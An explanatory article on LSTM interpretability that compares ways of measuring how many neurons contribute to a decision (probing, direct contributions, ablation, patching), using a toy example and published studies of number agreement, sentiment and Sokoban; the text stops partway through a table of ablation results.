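# How LSTM networks spread decisions over many neurons, and how to find the few that matter most

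## What is a neuron in an LSTM, and when does it contribute to a decision?

A long short-term memory network, or LSTM, is a recurrent neural network, which means it processes a sequence, such as the words of a sentence, one item at a time and carries a memory forward from each item to the next. Each neuron has its own memory cell, and gates that control how much enters the cell, how much stays and how much comes out. Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber published the design in 1997, and over the next two decades it became a standard tool for speech recognition, handwriting recognition, translation and language modelling. Transformers, which connect the words of a text directly to each other instead of through a running memory, have since become the dominant architecture for language.

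A language-processing LSTM typically has hundreds or thousands of neurons, and even a choice as small as "greets" or "greet" usually draws on many of them. A person can study five neurons closely but not thirteen hundred, so it would be useful to know which few matter most. But a neuron can matter in different senses. Its value may differ between singular and plural subjects, it may raise the score of the singular verb, or the network may fail without it. A neuron can meet any one of these criteria without meeting the others.

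### Inside one neuron

A neuron, for present purposes, is one coordinate of an LSTM layer. Papers also call it a unit, a cell or a channel. At each step t the layer receives an input vector x_t, and it still has its own hidden state from the step before, H_(t−1), a vector with one value from every neuron in the layer. From these two vectors and its stored memory, a single neuron computes six numbers. The equations below restate, for one neuron, those in PyTorch's *LSTM* documentation, the reference page of a widely used software library:

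```
i_t = σ(w_i · x_t + u_i · H_(t−1) + b_i)       input gate
f_t = σ(w_f · x_t + u_f · H_(t−1) + b_f)       forget gate
o_t = σ(w_o · x_t + u_o · H_(t−1) + b_o)       output gate
g_t = tanh(w_g · x_t + u_g · H_(t−1) + b_g)    candidate value
c_t = f_t × c_(t−1) + i_t × g_t                cell state
h_t = o_t × tanh(c_t)                          hidden value
```

Here σ is the logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The function tanh maps it to a value between −1 and 1. Each of the first four lines has its own weights (w for the input, u for the previous hidden state) and its own constant b, all of which are set during training. In a layer with 650 inputs and 650 neurons, each neuron has 5,200 weights and four constants.

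The fifth line, the core of the design, sets the cell's new content to a fraction f_t of the old content plus a fraction i_t of the candidate value. The cell takes in nothing new while the input gate is at 0 and keeps all its old content while the forget gate is at 1. Tanh then squeezes the cell's content, and the output gate sets how much of the result the rest of the network receives.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose a neuron stores whether the subject of a sentence is plural, and the sentence begins "the boys near the car". At "boys", the forget gate drops to 0 and clears the cell, the input gate rises to 1, and the candidate value is −0.9, so the cell state becomes −0.9. (The sign has no fixed meaning, because later weights can reverse it.) Over the next three words, the input gate stays at 0 and the forget gate at 0.98, so the cell state fades only to −0.9 × 0.98³, or about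 −0.85. If the output gate is at 0.9 when the network has to predict the verb, the hidden value is 0.9 × tanh(−0.85), or about −0.62. If the forget gate were at 0.5 over those three words, the cell state would fade to about −0.11. If the forget gate stayed at 0.98 but the output gate were at 0.05, the hidden value would be only about −0.03, even though the cell state would still be about −0.85.

Other neurons receive a neuron's hidden value but not its cell state. The hidden value goes to the layer above, or to the output layer if there is none. At the next time step, it also enters the gates and candidate values of every neuron in its own layer. A neuron can therefore affect a decision without being directly connected to it, by opening or closing the gates of other neurons.

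Not every LSTM follows these six lines exactly. The original had no forget gate, which is equivalent to fixing f_t at 1. That gate was introduced in 2000, according to *A Critical Review of Recurrent Neural Networks for Sequence Learning* (2015). In *LSTM*, Greff, Srivastava and colleagues (2015) used a standard version with "peephole" connections, which are extra weights from a neuron's cell state to its own gates. PyTorch leaves these out. They compared this standard with eight variants in 5,400 training runs on speech, handwriting and music. No variant was significantly better than the standard, and the most critical parts were the forget gate and the tanh applied to the cell state.

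### The decision and its margin

Much of what we know about single neurons in LSTM language models comes from one network. Gulordava, Bojanowski and colleagues (2018), in *Colorless green recurrent networks dream hierarchically*, trained it only to predict the next word in English Wikipedia text. The network converts each word into a list of 650 numbers and passes them through two LSTM layers of 650 neurons each, 1,300 in total. An output layer then computes a score for each of the 50,000 words in the vocabulary. Only the second LSTM layer feeds the output layer, so the first affects the scores only through the second.

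The decision of such a network is the option with the highest score. For many questions one restricts the options to two, and the grammatical task of number agreement is the standard case. English verbs take a singular or a plural form to match their subject:

- The boy near the car greets the guy.
- The boys near the car greet the guy.

The network receives the sentence up to and including "car", and the experimenter compares its scores for "greets" and "greet". The nearest noun is "car" in both sentences, so a network that matched the verb to the last noun would get the plural sentence wrong. The "decision" in these experiments is only the comparison between these two verb forms, and the network may score another word higher than both. Gulordava and colleagues also tested grammatical nonsense, sentences in which they had swapped each content word for a random one of the same type, and there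 neither verb form ever had the highest score in the whole vocabulary.

The margin is the score of the preferred option minus the score of the alternative. To turn scores into probabilities, the output layer exponentiates each score and divides by the sum of the exponentiated scores over all words. This sum is the same for both verb forms and cancels, so a difference in scores equals a difference in log-probabilities. A margin of 2.0 makes the preferred form e², or about 7.4, times as probable as the other. At 0 the two are tied, and below 0 the decision has flipped. The margin measures preference, not correctness, so a network can score the wrong verb form far above the right one. Still, the margin seems to capture something like confidence. In their Italian experiments, Gulordava and colleagues found that people chose the correct form more often on sentences where the log-probability difference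 favoured it more strongly.

On 41 English sentences from an annotated corpus, the five best networks of this kind averaged 81.0 percent correct at the task, against 65.9 percent for a rule that always picks the more frequent form. On the nonsense versions they averaged 74.1 percent, against 42.5 percent for the rule. These sentences are hard because at least three words separate the two that must agree. In *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019) tested the released English network on simpler sentences built from templates, 600 for each combination of singular and plural. It scored 100 percent on sentences like "the boy greets the guy", 92.0 percent on sentences like "the boys near the car greet the guy", and 87.2 percent when the subject was singular and the noun between it and the verb was plural.

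*Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies* (2016) had reported that a language model without explicit training on grammar did worse than chance on the harder cases. Gulordava and colleagues attributed their network's better performance to careful tuning, though they did not establish which part of the tuning was responsible. The network is small and old by present standards, but it is useful to study because it performs a real grammatical task well, anyone can download it, and several groups have studied the same 1,300 neurons.

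### Five claims behind one word

Given a decision and a margin, we can define what it means for a neuron to contribute. "Contribute" can mean at least five different things.

The weakest claim is that the neuron carries information. To test it, a researcher records the neuron's value on many sentences and trains a simple classifier, called a "probe", to predict from that value whether the subject was singular or plural. If the probe succeeds, the information is there, but the network may not use it. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller and colleagues, 2024), a survey of causal methods, warns that probing returns many false positives, because parts of a network often correlate with a concept without playing any causal role in it. This can happen in an LSTM neuron whose output gate is nearly shut, like the one described earlier. Its cell state separates singular from plural perfectly,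 but almost none of that information reaches the rest of the network. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point about language models by ranking three questions from lowest to highest: whether A goes together with B, whether changing A changes B, and whether changing A would have changed B for this particular input. Evidence that settles a lower question does not settle a higher one, and probing provides evidence only for the first.

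A neuron contributes directly when its hidden value, multiplied by its output weight towards the decision, moves the margin. This follows from the output layer's arithmetic. The score of an option is a weighted sum of the second layer's hidden values plus a constant, so the margin between options A and B is

```
margin = Σ_j h_j × (v_Aj − v_Bj) + (k_A − k_B)
```

where h_j is the hidden value of neuron j at the last step before the verb, v_Aj and v_Bj are its output weights to the two options, and k_A and k_B are the constants. Each term in the sum is one neuron's direct contribution. The terms add up to the margin exactly, apart from the constants, which is more than most measures of importance can offer. But the accounting covers only the last step of the route. Every neuron in the first layer has a direct contribution of zero, however much the decision depends on it. The same goes for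 whatever a second-layer neuron did earlier in the sentence to other neurons' gates.

A neuron can also contribute by being necessary, meaning that the decision flips if the neuron is removed. Lakretz and colleagues removed each of the 1,300 neurons, one at a time, and counted how often the network still gave the correct verb a higher score. This tests necessity on average, over a whole class of sentences. Their results table prints a dash wherever accuracy fell by less than 10 percent, so it would not show a neuron that is necessary for only one sentence in twenty. Removing neurons one at a time also misses redundant neurons. If two neurons do the same job and either would be enough, removing just one changes nothing, so the search finds neither. The network has something like this redundancy, since Lakretz and colleagues could still decode the subject's number for several words after leaving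 out the two neurons whose removal did the most damage.

A neuron can also count as contributing if it belongs to a sufficient set, which is a set of neurons that preserves the decision when all the others are removed. This test evaluates the set as a whole. A neuron may belong to one sufficient set but not another, and finding one set doesn't show whether others exist.

The last claim is that setting the neuron to a new value can change the decision. In *Sparse Interventions in Language Models with Differentiable Masking*, De Cao, Schmid and colleagues (2021) searched for such neurons in the Gulordava network, using an optimiser that chose which neurons to overwrite and what values to give them. An intervention succeeded if it made the less probable verb form the more probable one, pushing the margin below zero. A neuron found this way may still have contributed nothing to the decision on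 the original sentence. When the neurons were overwritten at every word, the optimiser set two of them to −1.00, the lower limit that a hidden value can approach.

### What to put in a neuron's place

Three of the five claims involve removing or changing a neuron, and there is no way to remove one without putting something in its place. The arithmetic of the next step needs a number. Mueller and colleagues write the effect as a difference between two runs on the same input, one with the neuron at its natural value and one with the neuron at some other value. Taking the margin as the quantity of interest gives the influence of neuron j:

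```
influence = margin(h_j as it is) − margin(h_j set to a new value)
```

Methods for replacing a neuron's value differ in the new value they write. Zero ablation writes a zero, mean ablation writes the neuron's average over some collection of inputs, and resampling writes the neuron's value on another, arbitrary input. Patching writes its value on an input chosen for comparison, usually a sentence that differs only in the respect under study, such as "the boys near the car" for "the boy near the car". Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish patching from the other three methods. Their replacement values carry no information about the current input, but a patched value may carry some, because it comes from an input that shares features with the current one.

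Lakretz and colleagues used zero as the "off" value for a neuron. This has some justification in an LSTM, because a closed output gate produces a hidden value of zero. But a given neuron may never be near zero in ordinary use, and De Cao and colleagues object that nothing guarantees that zero switches a neuron's function off. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), a study of transformer language models, also criticizes zero as an arbitrary value.

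Mean ablation replaces a neuron's value with its average over all sentences, so it measures the effect of the neuron's departure from that average. Suppose a neuron has the hidden value 0.6 and a weight difference of 2.0 in favour of the preferred verb form. Its direct contribution is 1.2. If its average is 0.5, mean ablation lowers the margin by only 0.2. The other 1.0 is a constant push towards that verb form and has little to do with this sentence. Whether to count it depends on whether one wants to explain the score or the response to the subject. For a change at the last step, resampling many times and averaging the resulting margins gives the same answer as mean ablation, because the output layer is linear. A change earlier in the sentence passes through the gates, which are nonlinear, so the two results can differ.

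Li and Janson distinguish two ways that replacing a component's value can do damage. It deletes the information the component carried, which is the effect the experimenter wants to measure. It may also "spoof" the rest of the network, because the new value can pass for information about a different input, or clash with what the other components carry and produce a state that never occurred in training. They propose using the constant that does the least damage on average, because any further damage from another uninformative replacement must be spoofing. In GPT-2 small, an early transformer language model, they measured how much performance fell when they ablated each attention head and each feed-forward block on a task of completing a sentence with the right name. For the median component, the damage under their constant was 11.1 percent of the damage under zero ablation, 33.0 percent of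 that under mean ablation and 17.7 percent of that under resampling. If LSTMs behaved similarly, most of the damage measured by zero ablation would come from the zero itself rather than from the loss of information. The percentages can't be assumed to hold for LSTM neurons, which are far smaller than these components, but the distinction applies to any network.

Experimenters can also choose whether to overwrite a neuron at a single word or at every word. For a second-layer neuron, zeroing the hidden value only at the last step before the verb changes the margin by exactly the neuron's direct contribution. Zeroing it at every word, as Lakretz and colleagues did, also removes the neuron's effects on other neurons at earlier words. Two experiments that both ablate neuron 500 may therefore measure different effects.

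Patching can also go in either direction. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) explains that writing values from the altered sentence into the run on the original tests whether a component is necessary to maintain the behaviour, while the reverse tests whether it is sufficient to restore it. In its worked example, a transformer has to complete a phrase about the Nobel Peace Prize. The two tests give different but correct results for the same circuit: the necessity test picks out an attention head, a neuron and the embeddings of "Nobel" and "Peace", while the sufficiency test picks out only the neuron.

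### Ten neurons and a margin of 2.0

An example small enough to check by hand shows how much the five claims can differ. Ten neurons feed the output layer, the constants are zero, and the network must choose between two verb forms. A neuron's weight difference is its output weight to the preferred form minus its output weight to the alternative.

| Neuron | Hidden value | Weight difference | Direct contribution | Margin after zeroing it |
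|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 2.00 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| B | −0.90 | −1.00 | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| C | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.3 | 1.7 |
| D | −0.50 | −0.60 | 0.3 | 1.7 |
| E | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.2 | 1.8 |
| F | −0.20 | −1.00 | 0.2 | 1.8 |
| G | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.1 | 1.9 |
| H | 0.04 | 2.50 | 0.1 | 1.9 |
| I | 0.50 | −1.00 | −0.5 | 2.5 |
| J | −0.80 | 1.00 | −0.8 | 2.8 |

Eight neurons contribute a total of 3.3 in favor of the decision and two contribute a total of 1.3 against it, which leaves a margin of 2.0. The last column never drops below zero, so no single neuron is necessary. Someone who ablated them one at a time would conclude that the decision does not depend on any particular neuron.

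Removing A and B together brings the margin to −0.1, which flips the decision. A flipping set is a set of neurons whose joint change reverses the decision. A and B are the only pair that does this by removal, but there are larger flipping sets. If B stays in place, flipping the decision requires removing A and at least four others, such as C, D, E and F. If A stays in place, it requires removing all seven of the other supporters. Every neuron in these two larger sets is needed, because restoring any one of them brings the margin back to zero or above. A search can therefore end with a set from which no neuron can be dropped, even though a much smaller flipping set exists. With ten neurons, one can try all 1,023 possible sets, but the Gulordava network has 844,350 pairs alone.

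Sufficiency gives a very different result. If the experimenter keeps A and zeroes the other nine neurons, the margin is 1.2, so A alone is sufficient. But each of the other supporters is also sufficient alone, including H, with a margin of 0.1. Zeroing the other neurons removes the opposition along with the support, so any positive contribution is enough. If the experimenter instead resamples the other nine neurons, and they contribute −1.5 in total on the other sentence, the margin is −0.3 and A is no longer sufficient.

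*Through the Looking Glass* (2026) reports the same behavior in transformers. When the experimenters replaced only the components their method had picked out, the results with zeros, means and resampled values agreed to within seven points. When they kept those components and replaced everything else, the prediction survived in 33 percent of cases with zeros and in 3 percent with resampled values. The paper's explanation is that zeros delete the opposing contributions, as in the toy case. A claim that a few neurons are "enough" therefore means little unless it specifies what replaced the others.

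A neuron that contributes little can still flip the decision if its value changes. H contributes only 0.1 because its hidden value is close to zero, but its weight difference is the largest of the ten. Setting H to −0.9 changes its contribution to −2.25 and the margin to −0.35, which flips the decision. G also contributes 0.1, but no value it can take would lower the margin below 1.7. B is the second-largest contributor, but it cannot flip the decision alone either. Its hidden value lies between −1 and 1, so its contribution can never fall below −1.0, which would leave a margin of 0.1. Only A and H can flip the decision alone. To find out whether H ever reaches −0.9 on a real sentence, we can patch in its value from a sentence of the opposite number.

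The table doesn't show which neurons carry information. J may well separate singular from plural subjects better than any other neuron in the list, even though it pushes in the wrong direction. Checking this would require its values on many sentences.

The number of neurons that made this decision depends on how we count them. Ten made a non-zero contribution, and eight of those supported the decision. Two are enough to undo it, one is enough to preserve it under zero ablation, and none is indispensable. All of these counts are correct, so one paper could report that a decision is widely distributed and another that it depends on a couple of neurons in the same network, without contradicting each other.

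It can help to have a single figure for how widely the contributions are spread, one that does not count a neuron with a contribution of 0.001 as a full participant. The effective number of contributors does this:

```
N_eff = (Σ_j |d_j|)² / Σ_j d_j²
```

where d_j is the direct contribution of neuron j. If k neurons contribute equally and the rest nothing, the formula gives k. If one neuron does everything, it gives 1. In the toy case the absolute values sum to 4.6 and the squares to 3.42, so the effective number is 21.16/3.42, or about 6.2. For the eight supporters alone it is about 4.3.

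The effective number measures only how spread out the contributions are. It does not predict how many neurons you must remove to flip the decision, which is two in this example. It can also change when the decision does not. Adding two more neurons that contribute +5 and −5 would lower the effective number from 6.2 to 4.0, but the margin would still be 2.0 because the two contributions cancel.

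## How many neurons take part in a simple decision?

For the ten neurons above, there were several different counts of how many took part in a single decision. Studies of trained LSTMs usually report only one or two such counts, each for a different network. Leaving aside studies of grammatical agreement, the networks steer a robot, classify reviews, label names, forecast prices and play games, and their layers range from a few dozen neurons to 4,096.

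### Direct contributions in a maze and in news text

The most literal way to count is to add up each neuron's direct contribution to the decision. Lee, van Baar and colleagues (2019) did this in *Analysis of the contribution and temporal dependency of LSTM layers* for a robot that plays a marble game, tilting a circular maze to bring a ball through four rings to the centre. A camera image passes through several ordinary layers, an LSTM layer, and then an output layer that scores five actions: a tilt in either direction around either of two axes, or no movement. The robot takes the action with the highest score.

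As with the two verb forms, an action's score is a sum of direct contributions. Lee and colleagues set negative contributions to zero, divided the rest by their total, and picked the largest contributors that together supplied more than half of that total. In the run they plot, under 10 percent of the neurons were enough at each time step. They don't give the layer's width, but they plot a neuron numbered 239, so a tenth of the layer is at least about 24 neurons.

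Setting negative contributions to zero changes how concentrated the score looks. In the ten-neuron example, the supporters contribute 3.3 in total, and it takes A and B to supply half of that. Measured against the margin of 2.0, A alone supplies more than half. If we also count the opponents, the absolute values sum to 4.6, and it takes A, B and J to reach half. The count is therefore one, two or three neurons out of ten, depending on the measure. Lee and colleagues justify their choice by saying that the winning action has the highest score and so favours positive contributions, but this leaves out the neurons that almost produced a different action. They also used the score of one action, not its margin over the runner-up. A neuron that adds 1.0 to all five scores would get a large share under their measure, although it has no effect on the choice.

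A figure of 10 percent is also close to what random contributions would give. If the contributions followed a bell curve around zero, half would be positive, and the largest 12 percent of all neurons would supply half of the positive total. If the hidden values and the output weights instead followed independent bell curves, their products would include more extreme values, and about 7.5 percent of the neurons would be enough. Lee and colleagues give only an upper limit, so the contributions in their network may be no more concentrated than in these random cases.

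A much smaller network gives a similar figure. In *What Part of the Neural Network Does This?*, Xin, Lin and Yu (2019) trained a single-layer LSTM with 50 neurons to find names in news text. It gives every word one of nine labels: the first word or a later word of a person, place, organisation or miscellaneous name, or "not a name". They published a sensitivity for each neuron and label, which is the neuron's average direct contribution to the label's score on words that receive that label, minus its average on all other words. For the first word of a person's name, the sensitivities range from −0.23 to 1.93, and six neurons, or 12 percent of the layer, supply half of the positive total. The effective number of contributors, calculated from all 50 sensitivities, is about 16 for this label and about 15 for the first word of a miscellaneous name. These figures are based on averages over many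 words, so the decision on a single word may be more or less concentrated.

In the maze, the contributors changed as the ball moved. Lee and colleagues gave four neurons as examples. Two were among the main contributors only while the ball was in a small region, and the other two only while it was in a particular ring. So more neurons must matter at some point in the game than matter at any one step.

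They also examined whether a neuron's gates open before its contribution rises. For each interval in which a gate stayed above a threshold, they counted the steps until the neuron's contribution first passed its own threshold. Over 40 simulated runs from different starting points, some delays exceeded 20 steps when the ball was about 9 pixels from the centre, while delays further out were 10 steps or less. They explain this by the ball accelerating faster near the centre, so that the robot needs more time to slow it down. This fits another experiment, in which they stopped passing the hidden and cell states from one step to the next. The robot could still move the ball inwards, but took longer to get it through the last opening than through the outer ones.

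However, part of the delay follows from the method. A neuron can hardly contribute before its output gate opens. The procedure also searches only forwards from the start of the interval, so it cannot find a contribution that came earlier. Lee and colleagues call the analysis preliminary, and they did not remove any neurons to check it.

### The sentiment neuron

In a much larger network, a whole decision seemed to depend on just one neuron. Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, trained a single layer of 4,096 neurons on 82 million Amazon product reviews. They used a multiplicative LSTM, a variant in which the connections between neurons effectively depend on the current input. The network learned only to predict the next byte of text, which is usually the next character. Radford and colleagues then applied tanh to the neurons'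 cell states at the end of a review and trained a separate linear classifier on these 4,096 numbers to predict whether the review was positive or negative.

The researchers trained this classifier with a penalty that pushes unneeded weights to zero. According to OpenAI's announcement of the work, *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* (2017), they noticed that the classifier used surprisingly few neurons, then found one that was highly predictive on its own. A simple threshold on this neuron classified 92.30 percent of IMDB film reviews correctly, compared with 92.88 percent for all 4,096 neurons together. Radford and colleagues took this to mean that a single number holds almost everything the network retains about sentiment.

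Radford and colleagues also fixed the neuron's value while the network generated new reviews. The reviews were positive when the value was 1 ("Best hammock ever!") and negative when it was −1, though some of the negative ones still contained positive sentences. The researchers suspected that this reflected the training data, which had more than five times as many five-star as one-star reviews.

But the other 4,095 neurons might also predict sentiment almost as well as the whole layer, so the two accuracies don't show that the information is in one place. In *On Interpretability and Feature Representations* (European Conference on Information Retrieval, 2019), Donnelly and Roegiest tested this by deleting the sentiment neuron from the classifier's inputs and retraining the classifier, using four collections of reviews. The table gives the percentage of reviews that each classifier got right.

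| Inputs to the classifier | Film-review sentences (Stanford) | Film-review sentences (Rotten Tomatoes) | Product reviews | Full film reviews (IMDB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All neurons | 91.76 | 87.52 | 91.38 | 92.28 |
| All except the sentiment neuron | 91.87 | 86.96 | 90.72 | 91.77 |
| Sentiment neuron only | 88.52 | 84.52 | 88.33 | 91.46 |

Deleting the sentiment neuron never lowered accuracy by more than 0.66 percentage points, while using it alone lowered accuracy by about three points on every collection except IMDB. Donnelly and Roegiest then trained 1,000 classifiers on the Stanford sentences, each with 100 neurons chosen at random. Most of them were more accurate than the sentiment neuron alone. When they instead deleted neurons from highest to lowest weight in the original classifier, accuracy fell to the level of the sentiment neuron only when about 100 neurons were left.

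A hundred neurons have an advantage over one. Even if each carries only a little information about sentiment, a classifier trained on thousands of labelled sentences can combine it. The experiment shows that the network stores sentiment in many places, but not that the sentiment neuron is ordinary. Donnelly and Roegiest also suggest that the neuron may make classification worse in some cases, but their evidence is a difference of 0.11 points on one collection, which is too small to mean much.

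They also made their deletions in the classifier, not in the LSTM. The results show that a newly trained classifier can work without the neuron, but not whether the LSTM needs it to write a positive review. The experiment with fixed values did change the LSTM, but it tested only whether an extreme value can change the text.

Using thousands of neurons did not make the decision robust. When Donnelly and Roegiest added the word "Wonderful" to the end of the Stanford test sentences, the accuracy of the classifier that used all the final cell states fell from 91.76 to 52.17 percent. The accuracy of a classifier that used each neuron's average over the whole sentence was still 89.13 percent. All the neurons receive the same last word, so having many of them does little to make the decision robust if their final values mostly reflect that word.

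### What happens when neurons are missing

Xin and colleagues removed neurons from the LSTM itself by setting their hidden values to zero, one neuron after another, starting with those most sensitive to a chosen label. They measured accuracy on text they had not used to compute the sensitivities. For each of the four labels they tested, out of nine, accuracy on the chosen label fell much faster than on the others, while overall accuracy hardly changed as they removed the first half of the ranked neurons.

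Xin and colleagues conclude that removing an arbitrary neuron has little effect on the network's overall accuracy, but that removing specialised neurons hurts the label they specialise in. The evidence for specialisation is stronger than the evidence about arbitrary neurons. Most words in a news text are not part of a name, so a network can miss many names and still label most words correctly. They also did not report removing neurons in random order, which would have tested the claim about arbitrary neurons directly.

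A specialised neuron could matter to more than one label. Neuron 10 was sensitive almost only to the first word of miscellaneous names, but neuron 17 was sensitive to both the first word of place names and later words of miscellaneous names. Neuron 38 ranked seventh for the first word of place names and fourth for later words of organisation names. When Xin and colleagues reached it while removing the neurons for place names, accuracy dropped on both labels.

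How much one neuron matters also depends on the task, even among networks of the same size. In *Response Characterization for Auditing Cell Dynamics in Long Short-term Memory Networks*, Hasani, Amini and colleagues (2018) trained four LSTMs with 128 neurons each. One recognised handwritten digits from a stream of pixels, one forecast the S&P 500 stock index, one forecast carbon dioxide levels at Mauna Loa, and one predicted the local structure of proteins. They ranked the neurons by how strongly each responded to artificial test signals, then removed them one at a time and measured the change in error.

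Removing neurons with strong responses made the digit network's accuracy fall "dramatically". The carbon dioxide network showed the same tendency, and in the stock network a few neurons at the ends of the ranking mattered more than the rest. In the protein network, the average error stayed the same whichever neuron was removed. The test signals alone would not have made this difference obvious, since the average response to a sine wave was similar in the digit network (0.73) and the protein network (0.68).

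Hasani and colleagues interpret the flat result as a sign that all the neurons in the protein network contribute about equally, but redundancy would produce the same result. Their published curves are also moving averages over neighbouring neurons in the ranking, so a single important neuron would barely show. The protein network also overfitted heavily as it grew, partly memorising its training examples.

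Hasani and colleagues also varied the number of neurons, N, from 32 to 320, and found that the average response fell roughly in proportion to 1/N. They take this to mean that each neuron needs to contribute less in a larger layer. The evidence is indirect, because they measured the responses of isolated neurons and left out the output weights. If contributions do shrink in the same way, removing neurons one at a time will have smaller effects in larger networks, even when the same proportion of neurons takes part.

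### Information in single neurons and in the whole layer

Sometimes each neuron carries little information alone, but the neurons together carry a great deal. Stepanik (2023), in *LSTM model predicting outcome of strategic thinking task*, used records of 100 people who played a version of rock-paper-scissors against a computer program. In each block of 40 rounds, the program followed one of three strategies. At level 0 it chose its moves with fixed probabilities, at level 1 it chose the best reply to a level-0 player, and at level 2 it chose the best reply to a level-1 player. Stepanik trained an LSTM with 50 neurons to predict the program's next move. In rounds where the program did not deliberately move at random, the LSTM was right 92 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for guessing.

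The LSTM's training did not include the strategy levels, but a separate classifier using all 50 hidden values identified the level in over 99 percent of test cases after a few rounds. When Stepanik joined two sequences so that the level changed halfway through, the classifier switched to the new level after a short delay. But plots of the individual neurons showed no obvious pattern that matched the levels or anything else relevant to the game. Stepanik concludes that the level is encoded in a combination of neurons.

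This may well be right, but looking at plots is a weak way to rule out information in single neurons. Training the classifier on one neuron at a time would have been a better test. Stepanik also found that LSTMs with fewer than 50 neurons predicted less accurately, but this doesn't mean that all 50 take part in each prediction. A network may need extra neurons to learn a task and not use all of them afterwards. Stepanik also read the hidden values without changing them, so we can't tell whether the LSTM uses the level to choose its prediction.

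In *Primate-like perceptual decision making emerges through deep recurrent reinforcement learning*, Wispinski, Stone and colleagues (2026) trained networks with an LSTM layer to judge whether noisy dots on a screen were drifting left or right. The networks received a reward for each correct answer and could choose when to respond. In 72.9 percent of the LSTM neurons, activity built up at a rate that depended on the strength and direction of the motion, much as it does in some neurons of the monkey brain during the same task.

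This is a far larger share than the 10 percent in the maze, but the two figures measure different things. The 72.9 percent includes every neuron whose activity has a statistically significant relationship to the motion, however little it adds to the score of "left" or "right". For the 10 percent, Lee and colleagues counted only the largest contributors.

### A wide plan and a narrow exit

A decision can also involve many neurons while it forms and only a few when it reaches the output. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) studied a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The network is a convolutional LSTM with three layers of 32 channels. Each channel is a grid of neurons that share weights, with one neuron for each square of the board. On a ten-by-ten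 board, the 96 channels contain 9,600 neurons.

Taufeeque and colleagues inspected every channel and classed 59 as "path channels", in which high activity on a square indicates which way a box or the player will later move from there. The other 37 represent the next move or the positions of objects, or have no function that they could identify. To test the classification, they erased the state a channel carried over from the previous step but let the network recompute the channel's value from the current view of the board. Doing this to all 59 path channels lowered the share of puzzles solved by 57.6 percent, compared with 10.5 percent for the other 37. Because the groups differ in size, they also tested 37 randomly chosen path channels, which lowered the share by 41.3 percent.

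The loss is close to 1 percent per path channel whether 37 or 59 are erased. If a handful of path channels carried most of the plan, the damage from a random selection would depend heavily on whether it included them. The average loss doesn't rule out such a handful, but it isn't evidence for one. Solving a puzzle takes many moves, so the figures describe a long series of decisions rather than a single choice.

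Far fewer channels were enough to change a single move. Four channels, one for each direction, collect the next move from across the board and pass it towards the output. Taufeeque and colleagues made the network take a different move in 99.7 percent of cases by overwriting these four, and in 88.1 percent by overwriting the 30 channels for box and player movement. A single-layer LSTM like the one that labels names has no separate group of neurons for passing on the decision, because all its neurons feed the output layer directly.

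Even a small fraction of a large network can contain many neurons. *State Stream Transformer (SST) V2* (2026) reports on a transformer with added recurrence, in which a small separate classifier reads 5,376 hidden values and decides whether the model should stop computing or continue. The experimenters zeroed the classifier's inputs and identified 107 as essential, with none dominant. That is only 2.0 percent of the total, but more than twice the number of neurons in the LSTM that labels names. This result concerns the classifier's decision, not an LSTM's. The classifier also was not retrained, so it could not make up for missing inputs as the sentiment classifier did.

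### The measurements side by side

The table groups the measurements by the sense of "contribute" that each one tested. Some studies appear more than once.

| Sense of "contribute" | Study | Network and decision | Intervention | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carries information | Radford and colleagues | 4,096 neurons, review sentiment | None | 92.30% correct from one neuron, 92.88% from all |
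| Carries information | Donnelly and Roegiest | Same network and decision | Deletion from a retrained classifier | At most 0.66 points lost without the sentiment neuron |
| Carries information | Stepanik | 50 neurons, opponent's strategy level | None | Over 99% correct from all neurons together |
| Carries information | Wispinski and colleagues | LSTM layer, direction of moving dots | None | 72.9% of neurons track the evidence |
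| Contributes directly | Lee and colleagues | LSTM layer, tilt of a maze | None | Under 10% of neurons supply half of the positive score |
| Contributes directly | Xin and colleagues | 50 neurons, label of a word | None | 12% of neurons supply half of the positive sensitivity for one label |
| Is necessary | Xin and colleagues | Same network and decision | Zeroing in order of sensitivity | The chosen label suffers most |
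| Is necessary | Hasani and colleagues | 128 neurons, four tasks | Removal one at a time | Uneven damage for digits, none that stands out for proteins |
| Is necessary | Taufeeque and colleagues | 96 channels, Sokoban | Erasing the memory of 59 path channels | 57.6% drop in puzzles solved |
| Is necessary | *State Stream Transformer (SST) V2* | Transformer with recurrence, stop or continue | Zeroing inputs to a frozen classifier | 107 of 5,376 values essential |
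| Belongs to a sufficient set | Taufeeque and colleagues | 96 channels, Sokoban | Erasing the memory of all but the 59 path channels | 10.5% drop in puzzles solved |
| Can change the decision | Radford and colleagues | 4,096 neurons, tone of generated reviews | Fixing one neuron at 1 or −1 | The tone usually follows the neuron |
| Can change the decision | Taufeeque and colleagues | 96 channels, next move in Sokoban | Overwriting four channels | A different move in 99.7% of cases |

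## Why do two neurons carry number agreement over long distances and many over short ones?

The studies in the table differ in network, task and method, so it is hard to know what makes a neuron count high or low. Number agreement in the Gulordava network is easier to interpret because only the difficulty of the sentences changes, while the network and the choice between singular and plural stay the same. On some sentences, removing one neuron reduces accuracy to chance, while on others no single removal has much effect.

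### Removing 1,300 neurons one at a time

Lakretz and colleagues zeroed the network's neurons one at a time and tested each removal on seven types of sentence. The easiest sentences have nothing between subject and verb, or only one or two adverbs ("the boy most probably greets"). The harder ones insert two adverbs joined by "and", a person's name, a second noun, or a second noun and an adverb. The table gives the percentage of correct verbs for the most important cases. A dash means accuracy fell by less than 10 percent.

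| Sentence up to the verb | All neurons | Without neuron 776 | Without neuron 988 |
|---|---|---|---|
| the boys | 100 | – | – |
| the boys openly and deliberately | 99.3 | 79.2 | – |
| the boys near Pat | 68.9 | 39.9 | – |
| the boys near the cars | 99.0 | 78.3 | – |
| the boys near the car | 92.0 | 48.0 | – |
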